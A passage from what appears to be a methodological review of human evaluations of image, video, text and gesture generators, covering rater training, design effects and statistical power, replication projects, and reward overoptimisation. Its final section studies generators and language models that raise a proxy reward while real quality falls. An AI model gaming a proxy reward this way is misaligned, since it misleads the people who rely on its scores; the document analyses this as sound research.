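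Training can change a ranking too. Zhang and colleagues asked people recruited through laboratories to compare videos from five generators on six questions, with and without training. The training consisted of written guidance for each question and worked examples. It raised alpha on all six questions, for example from 0.224 to 0.339 for video quality and from 0.145 to 0.236 for fit to the prompt. On fit, Videocrafter2 fell from second place to last, and Latte rose from fourth to second. On overall preference, Latte rose from last to third, and Videocrafter2 fell from third to last. Gen2 ranked first on every question, with and without training.

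After training, the laboratory raters ranked the models in the same order as crowdworkers with Masters status. Zhang and colleagues conclude that trained laboratory raters can produce results comparable to those of professional raters, but don't think they can fully replace crowdworkers, partly because laboratory raters tend to favour new models. The crowdworkers had received the same training, so the two groups may have agreed because they had learned the same definitions. At least six authors also took part in the rating.

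Teaching raters a shared definition is an improvement for a question like "does this video flicker?" It is less clear that it helps with "which video do you prefer?", because the guidance told raters to consider originality and emotional value, and ordinary users get no such guidance. If a paper claims that people prefer a model, readers need to know whether the raters were taught what to look for.

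### The prompts and the number of ratings

Agreement between raters depends on the prompts, even when the screening and form stay the same. In their main study, Otani and colleagues had Masters-status workers rate images from four generators on three sets of prompts. Alpha was 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for fit on COCO captions, 0.21 and 0.40 on PartiPrompts, and 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench. The researchers suggest that DrawBench is harder to judge because its long texts, rare words and misspellings often lead to pictures that fail badly.

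That is probably part of the explanation, but the COCO set also included real photographs and the other two did not. Alpha tends to be higher when the items differ more, because chance would then produce more disagreement. Photographs add a group of images that nearly everyone scores highly. On COCO, the variance of the average realism scores is 0.89 with the photographs and 0.24 without them. Comparing PartiPrompts with DrawBench is fairer, and the alpha for fit still falls by half there.

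The choice of prompts also affects the ranking. GLIDE, one of the four generators, matched COCO captions clearly worse than the other three, but on DrawBench it was level with two of them. In Zhang and colleagues' video study, Latte came second on overall preference for prompts about food, plants and scenery, and last for prompts about people. Each category had only about 25 prompts, so some of this difference could be chance.

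The choice of prompts can determine how much the rating method matters. Wiles and colleagues wrote the other half of their 2,000 prompts with help from a language model, aiming each prompt at a particular skill such as counting or rendering text. On these prompts, all four rating methods agreed about five of the six pairs of models. When the team kept only prompts with low disagreement between raters, conflicts between the methods became rarer in the first half as well. A paper that filters prompts this way needs to report it, because filtering leaves fewer and perhaps easier prompts and selects them after the ratings have been seen.

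Otani and colleagues give two different figures for how many prompts a study needs. In their review of other papers, they write that their COCO experiment shows a need for more than 500 samples for a stable ranking. Where they describe the experiment itself, they write that more than 100 prompts are needed for consistent conclusions. In the experiment, they repeatedly drew a random subset of the 1,000 captions, recalculated each model's average score, and looked at how far the averages moved over 500 draws. They don't define "stable" or "consistent", or explain why the two figures differ.

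Both numbers could be right, but for different rankings. The closest pair of models on realism differed by 0.39 standard deviations, and the closest pair on fit by 0.18. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 100 prompts per model to detect the first difference four times out of five, and about 480 to detect the second. Neither number works as a general rule, because a study needs more prompts when the models are closer. Halving the difference between two models quadruples the number of prompts needed.

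Otani and colleagues then varied the number of ratings per image. They chose 13 captions and, for each one, collected 60 ratings of the real photograph and 60 of an image Stable Diffusion generated from the caption. They then recalculated the scores from small random subsets of these ratings. With few ratings per image, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than the photographs on fit to the caption, a result the larger samples did not support.

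The team had picked these captions because three earlier raters disagreed about them, so the experiment exaggerates how unstable scores are for typical images. For some images, the 60 ratings had several peaks, which an average would hide, as if groups of raters had understood the picture or the question differently. For studies on a small budget, Otani and colleagues recommend reporting significance and effect size, and suggest trusting only differences of more than 0.5 points. That rule is too strict for large studies, since it would exclude their own finding that GLIDE looks more realistic than CogView2, a 0.37-point difference that is highly significant over 1,000 captions.

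### What 300 votes are worth

Suppose a paper reports that a new model won 56% of 300 votes. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives:

56% ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 300) = 56% ± 5.6 points

The interval runs from 50.4% to 61.6%, which just excludes 50%, so the paper can report a significant preference. But the formula assumes 300 independent votes, and votes on the same pair of images are not independent.

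The design effect measures how much this matters. If each prompt gets m votes, and ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same prompt, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes they are worth. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect. With a correlation of 0.3, the same 56% can mean quite different things:

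| How the 300 votes are spread | Design effect | Worth in independent votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 1 vote each | 1.0 | 300 | 50.4% to 61.6% |
| 100 prompts, 3 votes each | 1.6 | 188 | 48.9% to 63.1% |
| 20 prompts, 15 votes each | 5.2 | 58 | 43.2% to 68.8% |

Only the first design supports the claim that people prefer the new model. More raters would hardly help the last one, because even with unlimited votes on the same 20 prompts, the interval would still run from about 44% to 68%. A reader who knows only that there were 300 votes can't tell these studies apart.

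A correlation of 0.3 is not a pessimistic assumption. At a 56% win rate, it means that two raters agree on about 66% of pairs, compared with 51% by chance. For votes between two options, the correlation nearly equals Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa, so readers can use the agreement a paper reports in this calculation. Both kappas in the StruPO study were higher than 0.3, and the average alpha for side-by-side votes in Wiles and colleagues' study was 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on the other. With a correlation of 0.45, the interval for 20 prompts with 15 votes each would be 40.8% to 71.2%.

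Better agreement between raters widens the interval around the win rate, because a second rater's vote then adds little to the first. This does not mean that raters who agree are worse. If raters disagree because they are careless, the extra votes are more independent, but carelessness also pulls the win rate towards 50% and can hide a real difference.

A team could object that it used a fixed public list of prompts and makes no claim about any others. The narrower interval is then easier to defend, but the conclusion applies only to those prompts and, strictly, only to the images generated from the seeds used. Papers usually claim that people prefer the model, without limiting the claim to particular prompts or images.

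Raters cause a similar problem, because each one usually judges many pairs and brings the same taste to all of them. One rater may like glossy pictures and keep choosing the glossier model. If each rater casts b votes, and the correlation between two votes by the same rater on different prompts is r, the design effect in a balanced study becomes:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ + (b − 1) × r

Even a small r can widen the interval substantially when a few people cast all the votes. In the design with 100 prompts and three votes per prompt, an r of 0.05 gives an interval of 48.7% to 63.3% if 100 people cast three votes each, barely wider than before. The interval is about 41.6% to 70.4% if the same three people judge all 100 prompts. Three was the most common number of raters in the audit of text-generation papers.

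This is also a reason for caution about the speech experiment on instructions. In each group, nine listeners gave all 450 ratings of each program, and the published intervals, about ±0.1 points, are roughly what 450 independent ratings would give. Some of the differences between the groups could therefore come from the particular nine people in each. The comparison of screened and unscreened workers on Mechanical Turk doesn't depend on so few people.

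Teams can get a fair interval without estimating either correlation by resampling whole prompts, as the EPIC team did, and also resampling whole raters. Readers can do the same if the raw votes are public and labeled by rater and prompt.

### Statistical power

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. With 300 independent votes, a study has 80% power to detect a true win rate of about 58%. If the true rate is 56%, power is about 55%, so nearly half of such studies would miss the difference. If the 300 votes instead come from 100 prompts with three votes each, again with a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same prompt, power falls to about 37%. With 20 prompts and 15 votes each, it falls to about 15%.

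A team would need about 540 independent votes to have 80% power at a true rate of 56%. With three votes per prompt, it would need about 870 votes on 290 prompts, and with 15 per prompt, about 2,800 votes on 190 prompts. If votes are the main cost, adding prompts is much cheaper than adding raters for each prompt.

Low power also distorts published results. With 300 independent votes, a win rate has to reach about 55.7% to be significant. If the true win rate is 53%, the real lead over 50% is 3 points, but any significant lead will be at least about 5.7 points, nearly twice as large. A team that runs several small studies and reports only the successful one will therefore overstate its gain, even if it ran each study correctly.

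Ties need separate treatment, because they say nothing about which model is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares methods for answering questions about long videos, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired study can detect with 80% power. Applied to image comparisons, it is:

smallest detectable lead = 2.8 × √(share of pairs with a winner / number of pairs)

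The lead here is the share of wins minus the share of losses. With 300 independent pairs and no ties, the smallest lead a study can reliably detect is 16 points, or about 58% to 42%. If raters call a third of the pairs ties, it falls to about 13 points, or 40% wins to 27% losses. Readers therefore need the number of ties as well as the win rate to work out what lead a study could have reliably detected. A study can still detect a smaller lead, but less often.

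Papers rarely report statistical power, but *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) does. The SceneSmith system builds furnished 3D rooms from written descriptions. In the human study, 205 paid participants compared its rooms with rooms from rival systems and from versions of SceneSmith that lacked one component, giving 3,051 valid responses. The paper states that the study had 95% power to detect win rates of 63% or more, and that detecting rates of 53% to 55% would take 6 to 18 times as many comparisons.

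Those figures are correct. Each room-level opponent got about 220 comparisons. Reaching 95% power would take about 1,300 independent votes if the true rate were 55% (roughly 6 times as many) and 3,600 if it were 53% (roughly 16 times as many). No participant saw the same prompt twice, and the 220 or so votes on each opponent covered 179 prompts and averaged about one per participant. If the votes were spread evenly, the design effect was close to 1, and the team's simple test, which treats votes as independent, was reasonable.

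The power statement matters most for the results that were not significant. SceneSmith normally uses a "critic", a model that checks each proposed change to a room. The full system beat the version without the critic in only 51.8% of realism comparisons, with an interval from 45.2% to 58.4%. The interval and the power statement show that the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Without them, readers might conclude that the critic makes no difference to realism. This matters in practice because the version without the critic costs 70% less to run.

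*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a paper on assistants that adapt to a user's preferences, states the limits of one of its small studies. In that study, 34 people chose between personalised and ordinary responses, and picked the personalised ones 62% of the time. The team calculated that about 32 independent participants would be enough to detect a true rate of about 74%, well above the observed rate. They therefore present the 62% as a description of this sample, not as an estimate for people in general. If each person had cast one vote, the 95% interval would run from about 46% to 78%.

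## Attempts to repeat human studies

A repeat tries to keep everything about a study the same except the raters, unlike the experiments above, which deliberately changed parts of a study. Researchers who study generated text have run repeats more systematically than image researchers have.

### How many text studies a new team could repeat

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe the start of ReproHum, a project in which partner laboratories rerun published evaluations of text generators. They searched a leading language conference and a leading journal from 2018 to mid-2022 and found 177 papers containing the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They dropped 61 of these, including papers that only discussed human evaluation, studies that needed specialists such as doctors, and studies that would cost more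 than about $2,000 in rater payments.

Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the study. In 59 of the 116, the number of participants was unclear, and in 37 it was unclear what kind of people they were. The team emailed authors about all 116 papers and received replies about 45. Only 20 authors sent enough material to continue. Authors who could not help most often said that they had left the job, usually a graduate student position, and that the files no longer existed. After further rounds of questions, the team had complete details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

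It then chose six experiments to repeat and found errors in five. These included wrong figures in the published results, a faulty shuffle that left the items in a fixed order, and a method of combining judgments that picked one favoured rater instead of averaging. One experiment stopped raters who failed an attention check but kept their earlier answers. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) later reported flaws in every experiment the project had selected, including code that loaded the wrong systems' outputs. An audit of published papers would miss most of these errors, because a paper can describe a study in full even if the study was run differently.

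The team therefore changed its plan to correct and standardise each study first, have two laboratories run the corrected version, and compare the two results. The laboratories also stopped trying to match the original in every detail. Where something remained unclear, they agreed on a sensible design, reasoning that a sound result should hold despite small differences. It is reasonable to expect the same of an image study if its authors claim that people in general prefer their model.

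### What the repeats found

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats of six text experiments. Each repeat covered one question on one dataset. The laboratories worked from material the original authors had supplied, and did not discuss their studies with each other.

The organisers measure how far the scores moved with CV*, a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) corrected for small samples. With only two studies, it works out almost exactly as:

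CV* ≈ 100 × difference between the two scores / average of the two scores

The calculation first shifts the scale to start at zero. For example, one system scored 4.71 for readability in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat, on a scale from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 gives 3.71 and 2.85, and the gap of 0.86 is 26% of their average. The organisers call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

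CV* can be misleading for win rates. If raters choose a model 52% of the time in one study and 48% in the next, CV* is only 8, which counts as good, although the winner has changed. If they choose it 80% and then 60% of the time, CV* is almost 29, although both studies favour the same model. The share of system pairs that keep their order is closer to what a reader of an image paper wants to know:

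| What raters judged | Raters in each repeat | Average CV* | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Errors in definitions of scientific terms (both raters see one) | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a sentence rewritten in a new style keeps its meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
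| Overall quality of summaries (two repeats) | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 and 0 of 1 |
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning (two repeats) | 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both |

Five of the eight repeats put every pair of systems in the original order. The three failures look quite different from each other. In the study of rewritten sentences, nine of the 15 pairs changed order, but four of those pairs had originally been within 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The other five all involved one system, which fell from first place to last. In the study of definitions, the two original raters agreed that 16% of one system's definitions contained errors, while the two new raters agreed that 57% did. With only two raters each time, nobody can tell whether the task was unclear or one of the four raters was unusual.

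The study of summary quality most resembles an image study, because raters chose the better of two outputs. It reported average ranks, from which we can calculate win rates excluding ties. The new system, MemSum, beat its rival NeuSum about 60% of the time in the original, 55% in one repeat and 48% in the other. The organisers list between 63 and 67 items, and with 65 independent comparisons the original 60% would have a 95% interval of about 48% to 72%. Chance could therefore easily explain both the disagreement and the original lead. The ranks also imply that about 40% of the answers in one repeat were ties, against about 5% in the other two studies. The instructions allowed a tie only when the two summaries were identical, so somebody probably applied that rule differently.

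Where the human studies conflicted, the organisers gave the same task to language models as a check. The models' answers matched the original study on the definitions and the majority on the summaries, and were inconclusive on the rewritten sentences. This check is useful for a question like whether a definition contains an error. It would be less useful for a claim that people prefer certain pictures, because the models might all have a bias that people do not.

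Belz and colleagues also compiled all 26 results from their shared tasks between 2023 and 2025. With CV* cut-offs at exactly 10 and 30, eight have good reproducibility, 13 medium and five poor. These results are more mixed than those in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), which found reproducibility "worryingly low" for both scores and conclusions. The only experiment in the set on generated media compared how natural synthetic speech sounded. Its CV* was 14.6 across the original and two repeats, which each had between 34 and 157 raters.

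Studies with more raters generally reproduced better. Of the 14 results from studies with at least seven raters, 13 had a CV* below 23. Comparisons also reproduced better than absolute ratings, with an average CV* of 16 against 23. Part of that advantage probably comes from the measure. A new group of raters can be harsher and lower every system's score, as happened with the children's stories, but when raters choose between systems, one system's score can fall only if another's rises. The 26 results are also not independent, since eight come from two groups of authors.

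These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because ReproHum could repeat only studies whose authors replied, still had their files and agreed to take part. Those authors may well have been more careful than others.

### Gesture models under one protocol

The closest thing to a large re-test of generated media comes from gesture generation, in which a program animates a 3D figure to go with recorded speech. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 24 papers from leading graphics and vision conferences. Those papers' human studies directly compared only 19 of the 276 possible pairs of models. Of the 12 papers with such a comparison that the team looked at closely, none had released the videos its raters saw or said exactly which clips it used, so nobody could show the same videos to new raters.

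Nagy, Voss and colleagues then tested six published models under one protocol in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2025), with more than 600 paid raters and 16,000 votes. Each model's original authors retrained it on a common dataset and submitted five versions of each clip, made with different random seeds, so that they could not pick the best one. To judge realism, raters watched two silent videos and chose the one in which the figure gestured "more like a real person".

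The team turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings R gives the expected win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Motion recorded from human actors scored 1133 and the best model scored 1102, so raters would be expected to choose the model's motion over the recorded motion about 46% of the time. Ties count as half a win, and a clear preference counts twice as much as a slight one.

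A second test measured whether the gestures fitted the speech. Raters saw the same movements twice, once with the right audio and once with audio from another clip by the same speaker, and chose the better fit. If a model's gestures have nothing to do with the speech, raters should choose the right audio about half the time.

| Model | Realism in its own paper | Expected win rate against human motion | Score for the right audio |
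|---|---|---|---|
| ConvoFusion | chosen over human motion 43% to 47% of the time | 46% | about 50% |
| RAG-Gesture | chosen over human motion 43% to 47% of the time | 44% | about 50% |
| HoloGest | 4.47 out of 5, human motion 4.61 | 43% | about 60% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | no significant difference from human motion | 41% | about 57% |
| AMUSE | tied with or preferred to human motion 49% of the time | 14% | about 50% |
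| DiffuseStyleGesture | about 4.1 out of 5, human motion 4.2 | 8% | about 60% |

All six papers had reported realism close to that of human motion. The new study supports four of these claims and contradicts the other two. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may have done badly because adapting a model to a new dataset is hard, even for the people who built it. Alternatively, one team can retrain every model from the published code, as *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) does. This treats the models more uniformly, but the team may not know about undocumented tuning that the original developers did by eye.

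Results for DiffuseStyleGesture conflicted even before this study. Its own paper found it statistically indistinguishable from human motion, but in the HoloGest paper, with 30 raters, it scored 3.70 against 4.61 for human motion. In the new study the model's own authors prepared it and it still came last, so that result can't be explained by a rival team running it badly, as the HoloGest score might be. The later results seem to me a more believable guide to how the model compares with today's rivals, though raters in the first study may have had nothing better to compare it with.

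The results on speech are a weaker test of the earlier papers, because raters in the new study answered a different question. Five of the six papers had reported that their gestures fitted the speech nearly as well as human gestures, or better, but in the new study three of the six models did no better than chance. The earlier ratings came from asking people directly about fit, and people tend to rate smooth, lifelike motion as a better fit for the speech. In a 2020 competition, real human movements paired with the wrong speech scored higher for fit than every model's gestures. Repeating the earlier studies may therefore well produce the same misleading ratings. Image studies that ask raters about quality and fit to the prompt could have the same problem, if raters are more forgiving of a missing object in a beautiful picture.

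The supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2026) increases the number of votes to 20,000, and the six models still rank in the same order on realism. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of those votes are the original ones. The supplement also adds a seventh model, Seamless, which roughly matched human motion on both tests.

### Image generators

No one is known to have directly repeated a published text-to-image human study by having new raters judge the same images with the same form, though such a repeat could exist in a thesis or an appendix. Image research also has no known counterpart to ReproHum. Otani and colleagues note that researchers often share their model code but less often the interface their raters used, so a new team would usually have to rebuild it.

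Money is probably not the main obstacle to repeating a human study. Nagy and colleagues paid raters £5.25 for 25 video comparisons. At that rate, 300 votes cost £63 before the recruitment site's fees. Pairs of images also take less time to judge than pairs of videos.

Without direct repeats, the next best evidence would be independent studies that rank the same generators. Several large collections of human preferences could supply such rankings, but they differ in too many ways to serve as repeats of each other. For *ImageReward* (2023), a data annotation company recruited people to rank images made from real users' prompts. These people first rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, which may have affected their rankings. Otani and colleagues had crowdworkers score images one at a time, and some of the prompts were captions of photographs. If the two studies ranked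 a pair of generators differently, the prompts, the raters or the task could be responsible. In the study by Wiles and colleagues, changing only the rating method reversed the order of Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Some reversals will also happen by chance when two generators are close in quality. If the true win rate is 52% and two teams each collect 300 independent votes, they will name opposite winners about a third of the time. If the true rate is 58%, this will happen less than 1% of the time. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which collected rankings of images from many generators, found that raters agreed less when the two models were similar in quality. A reversal between a clearly good model and a clearly bad one is therefore much more informative than one between two neighbours in a ranking.

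### Why a repeat can fail

Missing details can prevent a repeat, as they did for most of the papers in the ReproHum search. They also make a completed repeat hard to interpret, because if the new team has to guess the instructions and gets a different result, the guess could be the reason. Unlike lost instructions, missing scores can sometimes be estimated from a chart. The paper on rewritten sentences showed its scores only in a bar chart, and the laboratory that repeated it estimated them to within about 0.3% by counting pixels.

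To find out whether a repeat got a different result because of its raters, a team needs to keep everything else the same and recruit enough people. It could, for example, have two groups of 100 raters judge the same images. If each group is internally consistent but the two disagree, they probably differ in taste or in how carefully they work. With small groups, the difference could just as well be chance. A repeat can also have too little statistical power to detect a real effect, so a non-significant repeat is weak evidence against the original result unless it is considerably larger than the original study.

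The generator may also have changed since the original study, which is mostly a problem when a company runs it on its own servers. The company can update or withdraw the model, and a new team may then be unable to get the same pictures from the same prompts. The evidence for this comes from text research. *What Limits Us?* (2026), which analyses the limitations that language researchers admit in their own papers, quotes one team's warning that its GPT-4 results may be hard to reproduce if the service changes.

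Saving the original images avoids this problem for teams that only want to check the raters' judgments. Nagy and colleagues released more than 750 of their videos along with the votes, so other teams can rerun their study without running any of the models. But testing whether the preference extends to new prompts or seeds requires the version of the model that the paper tested. If the company has withdrawn that version, nobody outside the company can do the test.

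A repeat can also match the original study because both contain the same error. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) points to software bugs that persist even when results reproduce. If the original team accidentally loaded images from the wrong checkpoint, a new team that reuses those files will probably confirm the mistaken result about which model people prefer.

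## Training runs in which the reward rises and the pictures get worse

LAFITE, the 2022 generator trained partly to increase CLIP's measure of how well an image fits its text, gave an early sign of overoptimisation in image generation. Otani and colleagues included it in their main study and, for the 1,000 COCO captions, computed CLIPScore, an automatic measure that also relies on CLIP.

| | CLIPScore | Fit to caption (raters, out of 5) | Realism (raters, out of 5) |
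|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 0.82 | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.78 | 4.35 | 3.09 |
| Real photographs | 0.76 | 4.78 | 4.49 |
| CogView2 | 0.68 | 3.55 | 2.19 |
| GLIDE | 0.68 | 2.96 | 2.56 |

By CLIPScore, LAFITE's pictures fit the captions better than the photographs the captions describe. Raters scored their fit more than a point lower than the photographs' fit and found them the least realistic of all. Otani and colleagues suggest that training against CLIP inflated the score. Stable Diffusion, which was not trained that way, also outscored the photographs, so CLIPScore may just not distinguish good pictures from very good ones. But LAFITE also outscored Stable Diffusion, even though raters clearly preferred Stable Diffusion for both fit and realism.

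The evidence comes from human raters, but it covers one finished model, and the study had no version of LAFITE trained without CLIP. Training with CLIP may even have helped, since raters ranked LAFITE second of the four generators for how well its pictures fit the text. The result therefore shows that the score was inflated, but not that the pictures got worse. To show a decline, a team has to measure the same generator at several points in its training.

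### Two curves from language models

The usual way to look for overoptimisation comes from research on text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the team tuned language models on one reward model, the proxy, and scored the results with another, the "gold" model, which stood in for people. They plotted the gold score against how far tuning had moved the language model from where it started, measured by KL divergence:

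KL = average of log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the original model)

KL is an average over the tuned model's own outputs, and it is 0 if tuning has changed nothing. As the tuned model moves further from the original, the gold score peaks and then falls behind the proxy score. Larger language models scored better overall but overoptimised about as much as small ones.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of preference data. If the reward model learned from M comparisons and the tuned model may move a distance K, the best achievable performance grows roughly as:

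√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once the distance K passes log M (up to a constant), where M is the number of comparisons, moving further brings no benefit. Doubling the useful distance would require squaring the number of comparisons, so collecting more ratings delays overoptimisation only a little.

In both studies a gold model supplied the judgments, which makes a full curve easy to plot. Most image studies have copied that design, so their evidence that the pictures got worse usually comes from a second automatic score.

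### DRaFT and the collapse to one picture

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which calculates how small changes to the generator would alter the reward and makes the ones that raise it. DRaFT maximised one aesthetic score over 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement learning, so its pictures also began to get worse sooner, while the reward was still rising.

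The team tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, to raise the score of a model that predicts how attractive people find a picture. The pictures improved at first, but later the generator collapsed and drew very similar high-scoring images. With CLIP as the reward, the score rose while image quality fell after many steps. When the reward favored images that are hard to compress, the results included an octopus with more than eight arms.

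Clark and colleagues saw these failures by looking at the pictures. They also tuned a generator on the preference model HPSv2 and checked it with another, PickScore. To limit the failures, they tried stopping early, penalising distance from the original generator, and shrinking the learned changes after training. Shrinking worked best, and they multiplied the changes by 0.75 before producing the sample images from their largest model. Their evidence covers several points in training but includes no human ratings.

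Their benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much of a gain comes from fitting the reward rather than from better pictures. On HPSv2, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.270, and the best of seven other generators scored 0.279. Tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 raised its score to 0.354, a gain about nine times that generator's lead over the original. Tuning it on PickScore with the same method raised its HPSv2 score only to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain. Both reward models predict what people prefer, so a real improvement should raise both scores. Tuning on a reward should raise that reward's score more than tuning on another, but a fivefold difference suggests that much of the gain is specific to HPSv2.

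Reward models can differ sharply in which pictures they score highly. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of programs that fill in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 favours bright, vivid and complex pictures, while PickScore favours dim, muted and simple ones. A second reward model is therefore an imperfect check on the first. If tuning on HPSv2 brightens the pictures, their PickScore may fall even if people like the change. Scores from two reward models that miss the same flaw could also rise together while the pictures get worse.

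*PRDP* (2024) used HPSv2 and PickScore together as a check on the same aesthetic score and the same kind of animal prompts. The aesthetic model looks only at the image and ignores the prompt, so a generator can raise its score without drawing the right animal. An earlier method, DDPO, overoptimised the score when it had no penalty for moving away from the original generator. A large penalty in PRDP's own method kept the pictures closer to their prompts, as judged by the two other models. In its general form, training with such a penalty maximises:

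reward − λ × KL

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that finding a good λ takes a lot of computing, and that the same λ gives very different results on different architectures. Readers therefore learn little about how far training moved the generator when a paper reports only λ.

### Kim and colleagues: people judge the finished model

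*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) first tests how well reward models agree with people. Its benchmark, TIA2, has 550 prompts with 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images each. Three people labelled each of the 27,500 images as a good or bad match for its prompt, and 42% of the images were good matches by majority vote.

A useful reward model should give a higher score to an image that matches the prompt well than to one that matches it poorly. On prompts that specify a number of objects, such as "three deer", CLIP did so 60% of the time, ImageReward 66% and PickScore 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. All three did better on prompts that name two different objects, with 72%, 77% and 79% respectively.

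The team's remedy, TextNorm, also scores the picture against altered prompts. For "two dogs" these might include "three dogs" and "three cats". If r is the original reward and τ is a constant that sets how sharply TextNorm reacts to differences:

TextNorm = exp(r(prompt)/τ) / [exp(r(prompt)/τ) + sum of exp(r(altered prompt)/τ)]

The result is close to 1 only if the picture fits its own prompt clearly better than the alternative prompts. A picture gains little from being attractive, because that raises its score for every prompt. Using ImageReward and PickScore together, TextNorm ranked a good match above a bad one 81% of the time on the counting prompts. The team had lightly tuned TextNorm's settings on the same benchmark, so that figure may be slightly too high.

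Kim and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of the prompts with each reward in turn, both by supervised tuning on the generator's own highest-scoring images and by reinforcement learning with DDPO. Three raters compared the results in 60 sets of four pictures. With supervised tuning, the TextNorm generator won about twice as often as its rivals on fit to the prompt, with similar image quality. Reinforcement learning improved fit more but lowered image quality. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because the people who labelled TIA2 had mainly judged fit, so the reward barely reflected quality.

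This is human evidence that tuning can improve what the reward measures while damaging something else, but it covers only one checkpoint per generator. The team also used the reward model to choose that checkpoint, taking the earliest one at which the most tuned images outscored the original generator's images. If the reward is still rising after quality has peaked, this rule picks a checkpoint from after the peak. A better reward model would then win partly because it led to a better stopping point, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

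The TextNorm paper supports its more general claim, that excessive tuning ruins both fit and quality, with example images. It came closer to measuring how human ratings change as the reward is optimized in an experiment without any training, in which a reward model picked the best of 16, 64 or 256 images. Picking from a larger pool optimizes the reward more strongly, much as longer training does, and the pictures that one model, BLIP-2, chose from larger pools looked worse. Raters judged selections from all three pool sizes, but they only compared TextNorm's choices with another reward model's from the same pool size, so their votes do not show whether quality fell as the pool grew.

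### Hong and colleagues: one reward up, others down

Hong and colleagues made the most detailed study of the problem. They tuned two versions of the image generator Janus-Pro, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for about 3,000 steps. Each run used one of four rewards: HPS, an object detector (GDino), a language model that judges how well the image matches the prompt (ORM), or HPS and the detector together. They tracked eight automatic scores throughout training.

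Each generator improved mainly on the reward it was tuned on and on similar scores. Tuning on the detector or ORM steadily raised those rewards, while HPS, the aesthetic score and a third measure of image quality fell. Tuning on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the two scores that measure how well an image matches its prompt. Three other scores, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any reward. Tuning on HPS and the detector together gave smaller, steadier gains.

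The published curves for HPS stop at step 1,200 because the scores begin to collapse soon afterwards. A team can at least see from such a collapse that something is wrong. In the detector and ORM runs the reward kept rising, so someone who watched only that curve would have thought the run was succeeding.

The team also looked at the pictures. HPS produced over-saturated colours, and the detector and ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. Every reward, including the combination, led to distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or merged bodies. To find out why, Hong and colleagues tested reward models on the 202 image pairs described earlier, in which only one image has obvious faults:

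| Model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Faulty image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Object detector (GDino) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

The 95% interval for HPS's 53% is about 47% to 60%, so HPS may have done no better than chance. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score, so training on them would not discourage such faults. The aesthetic score and MANIQA are more worrying because they usually scored the faulty image higher. Random choices would produce results this lopsided only about 2% and 0.4% of the time, respectively. Tuning on either could therefore encourage such faults. But Hong and colleagues selected these pairs to expose one weakness, so the figures don't show how often the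 models' scores match people's judgments of ordinary pictures.

Whether tuning did harm overall is less clear from the paper's benchmark results. On one benchmark, the language model GPT-4o scored pictures from the original and tuned generators:

| Generator | Fit to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, original | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Smaller, tuned on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
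| Larger, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Larger, tuned on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Larger, tuned on HPS and the detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

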